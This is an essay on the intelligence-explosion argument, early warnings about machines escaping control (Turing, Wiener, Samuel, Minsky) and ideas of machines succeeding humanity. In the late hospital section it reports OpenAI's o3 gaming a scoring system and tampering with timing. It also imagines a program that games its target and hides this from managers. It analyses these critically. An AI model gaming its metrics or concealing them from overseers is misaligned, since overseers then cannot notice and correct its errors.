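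Chalmers also required that the first machine be built by an "extendible" method, one that engineers can keep improving, as they can a computer program. People can already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they cannot improve that method enough to produce AI+. He made every step conditional on there being no obstacle, such as a disaster, a decision by people to stop the research, or a machine that does not want to build its successor.

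He did not need Good's third premise. By "soon" he meant within decades, so his conclusion allows each generation to take as long as the last. That would still lead to a vastly superior intelligence, but people would have much more time to respond. Whether there is an explosion in Good's sense depends on the speed, and Good gave no reason in his paragraph why the steps should get faster.

### A worked example

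The numbers here are an illustration and are not Good's. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each generation designs 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The second step takes 16 months, the third just under 11 and the fourth about seven. The total is

2 + 2(2/3) + 2(2/3)² + … = 2 / (1 − 2/3) = 6 years,

and it never exceeds six years however many generations there are.

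This assumes that every improvement is equally hard to find. If each design instead takes *d* times as much work as the one before, each step takes *d*/1.5 times as long as the previous one.

| *d* | Length of each step, relative to the one before | Time for ten steps | Time for any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 5.9 years | 6 years at most |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 8.9 years | 10 years at most |
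| 1.4 | 0.93 | 15 years | 30 years at most |
| 1.5 | 1 | 20 years | No limit |
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 52 years | No limit |

The steps speed up if *d* is below 1.5, keep a constant pace at 1.5, and slow down above it. In the bottom row, the machines keep improving, but the tenth step alone takes more than ten years. Machines can therefore keep designing better machines without an explosion, so "unquestionably" was too strong a word.

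The six-year limit should not be taken literally either. In the top row, the machines would have to complete the twentieth step in less than eight hours. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) concentrates on this problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proving that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If building and testing a new machine always takes at least three months and *d* equals 1, the steps stop getting shorter after the sixth, about five and a half years in. From then on there are four generations a year, eight times the original pace. People might find that very hard to keep up with, but the pace no longer increases.

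Ord also found that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a particular date. The equation behind the usual economic models excludes this possibility. He doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equations are useful if they fit for a while, as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs short of food.

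Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, was modelling the process with equations of this kind by 1985. He assumed that machines doing research would speed up the improvement of the computers they ran on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a more general model with the same elements as the example above: a gain from better machines, a growing difficulty, and a delay before an improvement helps with further research.

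### Diminishing returns, slow experiments and hardware

The economic evidence for diminishing returns is strong. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that fields such as farming, medicine and computer chips have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. By their estimate, doubling chip density takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the worked example, this means *d* is well above 1.

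The reply is that the explosion only requires the research workforce to grow faster than the difficulty of the research, and a workforce of programs can grow much faster than one of people. Chan and colleagues express this balance as *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers, and progress continues at the same rate. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

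Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whom Chan and colleagues cite, estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, these correspond to values of *d* from about 1.4 down to 1.24, all below the critical 1.5. Chan and colleagues calculate that at these values the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

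These estimates also differ from Good's idea because they concern efficiency, meaning the same ability for less computing, while Good was writing about machines with better ideas. A more efficient system can run as more copies, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Ord treats the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also do research on making themselves more intelligent. But nobody has yet measured how much harder that research gets as it advances.

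Another objection is that thinking faster does not make experiments run faster. A leading company's training run can take three months or more, and a researcher may have to wait for it to finish to learn whether a new design works. Chan and colleagues reply that engineers can improve an existing system without retraining it from scratch. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made training more efficient, so experiments could get shorter as the research advances. Both replies are reasonable for experiments run on computers, but neither applies to clinical trials, so AI research could speed up a great deal while medicine sped up much less.

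Hardware may be a harder limit, because someone has to build the larger successor in Good's scenario, and new chip factories take years. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. Chan and colleagues expect the software loop to be by far the fastest, because a company can start using an improved program almost immediately.

But software may need more hardware to keep improving, because researchers who test ideas on small systems cannot be sure that the ideas will work on large ones. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest systems, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point to a related finding that much of the past progress in algorithms has helped mainly on very large computers. In the extreme case, a new algorithm has almost no benefit until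 someone builds a computer big enough to use it. They add that this may be an accident of history, because companies were buying bigger computers every year and their researchers had good reason to look for ideas that suited those machines.

### Evidence from inside the companies

For sixty years the argument was about machines that did not exist. Researchers can now estimate how much AI systems contribute to AI research, though most of the figures come from the companies that sell the systems.

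Anthropic reported that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind that figure. In a test of research decisions, the company found that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its models of the year before. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

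These figures probably reflect a real change, but they do not measure progress in research. A program can write 80% of the code while people still decide what is worth writing. When Anthropic asked its researchers how much more productive Claude made them, they said about four times, but people are not good at judging this. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people have not necessarily become better at estimating their effect.

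METR's own tests are the best outside evidence of that improvement. They measure software tasks by how long a skilled person takes, and find the length at which a system succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023. By May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. The tasks are neater than real research, however, and Chan and colleagues note that systems that do well on such tests do not always make people more productive. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete.

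Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, tried to find out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort produces the same percentage increase in the efficiency of algorithms, and they estimate that a 15% gain in efficiency raises the index by about one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because each point gained then leads to at least one more.

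They estimate the actual effect at about 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's systems gained 16 points. If Claude had no effect on productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's researchers claimed, each point raised productivity by about 9%. For each point to add 15%, Claude would have had to make the researchers roughly nine times as productive. A gain of one point now leads to a further gain of a little over half a point, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and computers.

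This calculation is independent, but it relies on the self-reported fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is very likely an overestimate, which makes their conclusion safer, because a smaller gain would put the effect even further below 15%. Their other assumptions are less secure. They had no data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, and they took the return to research effort as 1, below the range that Chan and colleagues cite. With a return of 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the estimated 9%. They also expect the effect of each point to keep growing, since a system that can do whole research tasks adds more than one that completes lines of code.

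Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI has not yet passed the threshold and that newer systems are probably getting close, but they rely on work by Cunningham and colleagues for this rather than a measurement of their own. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The company scientists know the evidence better than outsiders do, but their employers would also gain if people believed their products were about to become far more powerful. That interest less easily explains why these scientists ask governments to inspect their employers and prepare limits on how fast the companies may proceed.

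Forecasters disagree about how likely an acceleration is. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, highlights another result of the late-2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 53% gave at least even odds to an intelligence explosion, defined as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years because AI had taken over most research. In August 2025 METR published forecasts for a much smaller acceleration, a tripling by 2029 of the growth rate of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%.

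The companies could narrow this disagreement without revealing how their systems work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish what share of their research budgets goes to staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory. Outsiders could then recalculate the 15% and the 9% each time a company released a new system.

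## Warnings that machines would escape human control

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Other scientists had already doubted that such a machine would be docile, and their doubts combined three worries. Machines might become more intelligent than people and take charge. They might follow instructions exactly when people had meant something else. Or they might work too fast, or in too complicated a way, for anyone to notice a mistake in time.

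A machine can cause one of these problems without the others. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, though the software was far less intelligent than the people trying to understand it. A machine could also be much more intelligent than its owner without harming him, if their goals matched. The remedies differ too. A clearer instruction helps when a machine is following a bad one, but it does little if nobody can see what the machine is doing.

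### Turing's expectation

Turing gave two talks on the subject in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast in May, he said that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity. People didn't worry about that, he said, because they had lived alongside these animals for a long time without the animals becoming much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

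In the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing went further. He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Once machines had started to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to "take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

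Turing's "therefore" needs more support than he gave it. A machine that never dies and never stops learning may become very intelligent, but he did not say why it would seek control, or how it would take control from people who could turn off its power. Butler's novel at least suggests how this could happen. A writer in the novel argues that people already spend their lives tending machines and could not live without them, so the machines can come to dominate without a fight.

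Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant any of this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the takeover passages in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". In 2015 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot wrote that Turing was making fun of the panic about runaway machines, though she acknowledged that his "gentle mockery" had a serious edge. A reading from 2023 interprets the jokes as satire of intellectuals who, to protect their position, insisted that no machine could think. On this reading, Turing really did hope that machines would rival such people and spread their power more widely.

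The best evidence for the 2023 reading is that Turing kept returning to the same argument between 1947 and 1951. In 1948 he wrote that people were unwilling to admit mankind could have intellectual rivals, and that intellectuals had the most to lose from such rivals. The next year he told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with people in every intellectual field. He added that another machine would be the best judge of a machine's sonnet, and the *British Medical Journal* wrote that he was probably not being too serious. In 1950 he discussed the view that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He thought people who held this view needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they seek it in the transmigration of souls.

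Turing probably did believe that machines could overtake people. He spent five years arguing that it was possible, which someone who only wanted to mock the fear would hardly do. But his jokes make it hard to believe that he was frightened, and he did not propose safeguards or ask anyone to slow down. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the second talk, fairly, as an early statement that machine intelligence could lead quickly to machine takeover, but the talk was more a forecast than a warning.

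### Wiener's argument

In 1950, Norbert Wiener thought machines were far too crude to take control by themselves. By December 1959, when he gave a talk warning about them to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, some machines could learn, and he had become much more worried. The association's journal, *Science*, published the talk in May 1960.

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by arguing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He was rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People inferred from this belief that they could always interfere with a machine and change its course.

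His evidence was IBM's checkers program, evidently the one Arthur Samuel wrote. Such a program rates a position by counting features, such as extra pieces and available moves, multiplying each count by a weight, and adding the results. Suppose an extra piece has a weight of 3 and an extra move has a weight of 1. A position with one more piece than the opponent but two fewer moves scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the program rates it as favorable. If the program then learns from past games to give each move a weight of 2, the same position scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the program avoids it.

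According to Wiener, a program of this kind could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Samuel put the figure at 8 or 10 hours. He had given the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but had not told it how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad. Wiener saw originality both in the program's moves and in the weights behind them. Mendon-Plasek points out in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that early researchers often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for originality.

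Wiener accepted that people could perhaps understand any part of a machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he warned that they might understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than people do can finish its task long before they understand how it did so, by which time their criticism is of no use. He compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react. Learning makes the problem worse, because the designer no longer knows many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

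This is also why Wiener thought the ability to stop a machine was not enough. A paralysed patient cannot stand up because he cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia has working muscles, but he cannot stand up either, because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Wiener compared this second patient to someone who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to use it. His example was a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

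The factory also has the wrong goal, because its owner wants profits but asked for bottles. Wiener illustrated this with old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 without specifying anything else, and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener had been using the story for more than ten years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his unpublished 1949 essay, in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to ask.

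The 1960 article connects this worry to the one about speed. If people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". An exact statement of the purpose is essential only when nobody can correct it later. People often give each other vague or mistaken instructions, and this usually does little harm because they can correct them as they go along.

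Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought learning machines might well be used to decide when to fire missiles. Humanity would probably not survive enough nuclear wars for the machines to learn from them, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country.

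Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing. He argued that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that nobody can be completely both. He thought a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the duller Roman who owned him, and concluded that Butler's catastrophe comes closer as machines become more intelligent. But the philosopher already had his own interests when he was enslaved, while a machine has only those its makers give it, on purpose or by accident. Wiener did not explain how this would happen. His examples of the bottle factory and the war game do not depend on the comparison.

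### Samuel's refutation

Newspapers simplified Wiener's argument, and one headline that Freethink reproduces was "Machines That Think Held Evil". Samuel, who had written the program that Wiener relied on, answered him in *Science* in September 1960. He agreed that machines can outdo their designers and be dangerous, as cars can, but he denied that machines can have a will, or originality in any deeper sense.

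Arthur L. Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie", in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, unless it malfunctions, a machine produces only what people have put into it. In his view, any intentions it appears to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules, and it cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed. He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

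Everything a checkers program produces follows from its rules and the games it has played, but this does not mean that anyone knows what it will produce. The rules of chess determine the best opening move, yet nobody knows what it is. Turing had made the same point in 1950 about a similar remark by Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's plans for a computer. He said people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

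Samuel's reply therefore affects some of Wiener's premises much more than others.

| Wiener's premise | Does Samuel's reply defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Machines can outperform their designers | No; Samuel agreed, and his own program did |
| Learning can produce strategies that nobody foresaw | Only if originality requires a will |
| People may understand a machine too late to intervene | No |
| The purpose people state may differ from the one they want | No; his account of machine intentions supports it |
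| More intelligent machines become less obedient | Yes, if only a will of their own could make them disobey |

Samuel's most important premise was that a machine follows the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance". Such a machine carries out its instructions literally, which is what Wiener feared. Wiener also used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. The broom needs no will to do this, unlike a genie that deliberately twists a wish.

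Samuel may have found the problem hard to take seriously because he worked on checkers, where the rules say exactly what counts as winning. Yet his own program had a version of it. The program adjusted its weights so that its immediate rating of a position matched the rating it got by looking several moves ahead, regardless of whether it won. This was a poor stand-in for good play, because the two ratings would also match perfectly in a program that rated every position the same and played terribly.

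Samuel protected the program against this by giving extra pieces a large weight that it could not change. Even so, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto report in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the program sometimes got worse with practice. Samuel had to reset its largest weight to zero to get it improving again. He could do this easily because he could see that the program was playing badly, and a lost game of checkers hurt nobody. His experience confirms Wiener's point about purposes, but it also shows why Samuel was not alarmed.

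Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, an editor asked him to comment on one of Wiener's calmer papers, from the early 1950s. In drafts of his comments, Samuel (1981) praised that paper and accused Wiener of later developing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He noted that Wiener had once been calm because he expected computers to remain far inferior to brains, and that the gap had since narrowed greatly. Samuel thought Wiener's earlier conclusion still held, but gave no new argument for it.

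Samuel also complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for "man's failings". This is a fair reply to the comparison with slavery, but in the war game, people made the mistake when they wrote the rules for victory. Wiener worried that a fast machine could turn that mistake into a disaster before they noticed it.

### A hospital that is paid by the score

A hypothetical example shows how much of the dispute is about facts and how much is about words. A learning program manages a hospital's emergency department, where the real aim is to treat patients quickly. The program's score is the percentage of patients who see a doctor within four hours of registering. A hundred patients arrive each day, and at first doctors can see 80 of them within four hours. The program tries different rules and keeps whichever scores highest.

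| Rule | Score | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Register everyone on arrival | 80 | 20 wait more than four hours |
| Register everyone on arrival and order tests sooner | 85 | 15 wait more than four hours |
| Keep patients in ambulances until a doctor will soon be free | 100 | 20 still wait more than four hours, and the ambulances cannot answer other calls |

The program chooses the third rule, although only the second helps patients. Everything Samuel said about machines is true of this program. It has no will, the managers chose the score, and a programmer told it to keep whatever raised that score. Holding patients outside in ambulances is a subsidiary intention that follows from those instructions, but it is still bad for the patients.

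Wiener's worry about purposes fits the case better, and his worry about supervision also applies, though not quite in the way he anticipated. The managers judge the program by its monthly score, which has just risen from 80 to 100. They rely on that score to detect problems, but the program has learned to raise it, so they have less reason to investigate than before.

A defender of Samuel could reply that somebody will soon notice the ambulances. The managers can then start the clock when a patient arrives, and the program will have to look for real improvements. This is a good reply for a hospital, where the queue is visible and the managers can change the rule in a day, but a bad one for a machine that launches missiles. In practice, the two men disagree about how often people will notice a mistake before it does serious harm, and the answer varies from one use to another.

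The example also shows that bad targets are a problem even without computers. In 2008 British newspapers accused hospitals of keeping patients in ambulances to meet a real four-hour target. A learning program searches faster and more widely than people do, and it can try thousands of rules, including some that a manager would be ashamed to suggest.

Recent AI systems have behaved much like the hospital program. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a piece of software run faster, instead found the answer the scoring system had already worked out and returned it. The model also interfered with how the running time was measured. Nobody had told it to cheat, and METR found that such models could tell that users did not want this behaviour. This supports Wiener's point about purposes and makes it hard to maintain Samuel's view that a machine must be told how to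 proceed, though people did choose the training that produced the behaviour. Supervision has also become harder. By Anthropic's own figures, AI now writes most of the code the company approves, which is more than people can easily check line by line. But Samuel could have accepted both findings and kept his main claim, because neither requires a machine to have a will.

### Minsky and the off switch

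The disputed 1970 *Life* article brought these worries to a mass audience. Its quotations are poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but its arguments are worth considering whoever made them.

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) attributes to Minsky the warning that limited human minds may be unable to control immensely intelligent machines. Its best-known line, also attributed to Minsky, is that if people are lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". A machine could test its important decisions for their value to people, but if it could write its own programs, it could also write one that overruled the test. Darrach concludes that a machine would need only creativity, not malice, to do this.

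The most useful part of the article is about switching the machines off. Minsky supposedly said that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defences would be like cutting off its food supply, and that the Russians, who were only about three years behind in AI, would then have America at their mercy. Darrach noted that telephones, power grids, airlines and food distribution already depended on computers. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, who does not know when to stop the machine, a government in this position might know that its machine was dangerous and still be unable to stop it without doing too much harm to the country.

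According to the article, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert thought people must solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential. Many computer scientists, most of them hardware engineers, dismissed talk of independent machines as "cybernetic hoopla". *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that in the same year Good also argued that a power switch would not be a complete safeguard and that people should pay attention to a machine's "motivation".

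McCarthy suggested a simpler precaution in 1976. He distinguished programs that give advice from programs with the power to act, and said nobody should give a poorly understood program that power where its actions could cause a disaster. This would have kept Wiener's learning machine from controlling the missiles. It would work less well if people habitually did whatever the program advised, so McCarthy also distinguished using a program for ideas from following it trustingly.

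Minsky gave his own warning in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984), which he later revised for the web. He expected people to stop writing programs step by step. Instead, they would show a computer what they wanted through gestures and examples, and a large program that understood their intentions would write the code. Many people now program with AI in a similar way, although they mostly describe what they want in words.

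Minsky thought this convenience carried a risk. The more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more can go wrong, and they may discover too late that the servant has misunderstood the goal. He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", the same two stories Wiener had used.

Minsky then argued that people's goals are themselves ambiguous, a difficulty that Wiener had missed. Wiener's advice was to make sure that the machine's purpose is the one we really desire, which assumes that we have a definite purpose and only need to state it properly. Minsky thought this assumption was self-deception. The hospital's managers may want short waits, careful treatment and low costs without having decided how much of one to give up for another. If so, no score can express what they want, however carefully they write it.

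This makes Wiener's standard impossible to meet in full, but people can still rule out many outcomes. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" may not have known exactly what he wanted from life, but he did not want his son to die. This uncertainty also strengthens the case for being able to correct a machine, since people often learn what they want only after they see what they got.

Minsky's gravest warning was about programs that make themselves more powerful. He thought people would want to build them both to gain power and to avoid the effort of working out what they wanted. A person granted three wishes, he thought, might well use the first to have the genie tell them what they wanted most. He warned that with machines this powerful, the slightest carelessness in design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of human ones.

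Minsky supported this with examples from fiction, such as *Colossus* and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The hospital program suggests a more ordinary way it could happen. A version able to predict its managers' actions could work out that they would start the clock earlier if they found out about the ambulances, and that its score would then fall. Hiding the ambulances would keep the score at 100. The program would still have no will of its own, and concealing the queue would be one more subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, but the managers could no longer rely on noticing the mistake.

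## Machines as humanity's successors

Writers since the nineteenth century have predicted that machines will replace people as the leading form of intelligence, and they have disagreed about whether this would be a loss. In 1984 Minsky warned that powerful machines might put their own goals ahead of human ones. Ten years later he asked in an essay whether robots would inherit the Earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children," a description that makes a takeover sound much less alarming.

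### Butler's call to war

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants and animals had. In his account, machines evolved through selection for their usefulness to people instead of natural selection.

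Samuel Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. At first he made this sound pleasant, saying that the machines would feel no jealousy, greed or guilt, and would treat people kindly because they needed them for fuel, repairs and building new machines. But near the end he demanded "war to the death" against every machine. He added that any objection that this was impossible only proved that people were already slaves.

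*AI Risk & Opportunity* lists Butler's letter as a warning of existential risk that recommends giving up machines, but quotes only its most serious sentences. Butler also called a watch a beautiful little animal, looked forward to the courtship of steam engines, and claimed that eating meat had made farm animals happier. These passages, and his reliance on a newspaper's printing press to publish the letter, suggest that he did not seriously want every machine destroyed.

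Butler was still interested in the idea that machines could succeed humanity. He developed it in *Erewhon*, the novel that Turing cited in 1951, and denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin. He had also noted that people would be safe only as long as machines needed them to reproduce. Moravec later predicted that machines would be able to reproduce without people.

### A new kind of descendant

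In a March 1982 television interview, the BBC's *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982*, Fredkin named three great events in history. He called the creation of the universe "obviously the biggest and most important". The others were the appearance of life and the appearance of artificial intelligence, which he called "equal in importance", presumably to life, since he had just put the universe first. He described AI as a very different kind of life, capable of intellectual achievements that people can hardly imagine.

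Fredkin ranked the arrival of artificial intelligence as the third great event in history, but his remarks leave open whether it would be good for the people who lived through it.

Moravec was more definite in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected a "postbiological" world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He pointed out that our distant ancestors passed on almost everything through their genes, but people now also pass on a fast-growing stock of knowledge in books and computers. This culture still depends on people to maintain it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it will no longer depend on people, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

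Moravec called the succession from humans to machines a "genetic takeover". He took the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first living things were clay crystals and that DNA later displaced them.

Five years later, Moravec (1993) described in *The Age of Robots* how people might live through the change. He expected robots to match the brainpower of reptiles in 2000–2010, then of mammals and other primates, and to reason like people in the 2030s. Robot companies would do all the work and pay taxes, and governments would lower the pension age "towards birth". Only humans would vote. Engineers would build the law into the companies' motives to keep them from cheating. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligent machine would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with enough severance pay for "a comfortable space homestead".

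This is a much gentler future than the one in *Mind Children*, but it requires voters to keep control of companies far cleverer than they are. Moravec expected those companies to study their customers' minds and manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers". The customers would also be voters, and taxes would be the companies' largest expense, so the companies would have a reason to influence how they vote. Moravec relied on the built-in laws to prevent abuse, though he admitted the companies would sometimes interpret them creatively.

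Minsky imagined people turning into machines. As early as 1966 he had wondered whether people could keep control of superior machines, "assuming that we would want to" (quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*). In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he expected doctors to replace worn-out organs, then connect new devices to the brain, and eventually replace every part of the brain. He therefore saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them", and adopted Moravec's term "mind-children" for future intelligent machines.

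He also thought that a replacement brain would not need to store much. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people learned and later remembered no more than about two bits of information per second. Someone who kept this up for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would collect about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. But Landauer's figure comes from tests of recall, and Minsky had no well-founded estimate for skills such as painting or skiing. A person's character may be even harder to measure.

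The term "mind-children" obscures an important difference between people who gradually become machines and machines that were never human. A woman who replaces her brain piece by piece and still remembers her wedding afterwards may have survived the change, but a robot that a company builds from scratch is a different person, if it is a person at all. Minsky's reason for rejecting "us" and "them" applies to the woman, but it does not show that the robot is one of us.

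### Whether replacement is continuation

The case for welcoming succession has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters about humanity is its intelligence and culture, and not its biology.
2. Machines can carry on that intelligence and culture.
3. So if machines replace people, what matters about humanity continues.

The claim that biology is not what matters most is easy to accept, since people admire Shakespeare for his writing rather than his DNA. Moravec once said that he had no loyalty to DNA, and the novelist Brad Leithauser used the remark as the title of his *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*.

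But people matter for more than their culture. Suppose everyone in a village dies and a museum keeps recordings of their songs. The recordings do little to make up for their deaths. Moravec could answer that machines would do more than a museum, because they would write new songs. Strangers who moved into the empty houses, learned the old songs and added to them would also do more than a museum, but the villagers would still be dead.

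Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, doubted that machines could carry on human culture intact. He argued that people can enjoy *Gilgamesh* or *Hamlet* long after they were written because they share the characters' helplessness in the face of death. Art made by immortal beings would be in a new language, and much of what people now value would "suffer in translation". He also suggested that people who made themselves immortal might make themselves extinct. Still, modern audiences enjoy Greek tragedies without believing in the Greek gods, so people can understand much of a work even when they no longer share something it took for granted.

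Even if both premises are true, they do not show that replacement is harmless. Machines and living people could carry on human culture together, so a reason to be glad that the machines exist is not a reason to be untroubled if people disappear.

Moravec's best answer was that people could become machines themselves. In a passage that Leithauser quotes, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time. The patient can press a button to compare each simulated layer with the original tissue, and the surgeon removes the tissue once the patient is satisfied that they feel the same. If this worked, machines could succeed humanity without killing anyone who agreed to the operation.

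The button is a limited test of whether the patient has survived, because an accurate simulation would make the patient report no difference either way. Moravec also expected people to keep spare copies of their minds. If a surgeon copied a brain without damaging it, the patient and the copy would both wake up with the same childhood memories. The patient would then have good reason to object to being killed, even though the copy would live on.

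### Good's empty world

In a 1970 paper on the social effects of computers, excerpted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good imagined that machines had taken over and humanity had died out. The machines' society would go on in a "complex and interesting manner", but if machines cannot be conscious, it would be pointless because there would be "no one there to be interested". He called this a "zombie world" and gave it a value of zero.

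Good wrote that in many human societies, most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He thought such a society had negative value while it remained in that condition, so the zombie world, with a value of zero, would be preferable.

Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose a society's value is the sum of its members' well-being, and a life that is neither good nor bad counts as zero. In a society of 100 people, 90 have a well-being of −2 and ten have +5. The total is −180 + 50 = −130, so an empty world, worth zero, is better. If the 90 have +2 instead, the total is +230, and an empty world is much worse. Now suppose a society of conscious machines is worth +500 if they are mostly content and −500 if they are mostly miserable. It could then be better or worse than either human society.

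| | Machines feel nothing (0) | Machines are content (+500) | Machines are miserable (−500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most people live badly (−130)** | Machines better | Machines better | People better |
| **Most people live well (+230)** | People better | Machines better | People better |

Most people today probably live well enough for the bottom row to apply. About three quarters of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with about a tenth now, and in most countries most people say in surveys that they are happy. Poverty also does not make a life worse than nothing, and the great majority of poor people would agree.

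Even a society in the top row would do better to become less miserable than to go extinct. One generation at −130 followed by two at +230 totals +330, which would be lost if the society ended during its bad generation. Good's comparison therefore favours the zombie world only if the misery lasts. He did not recommend extinction, and he began the comparison with "perhaps".

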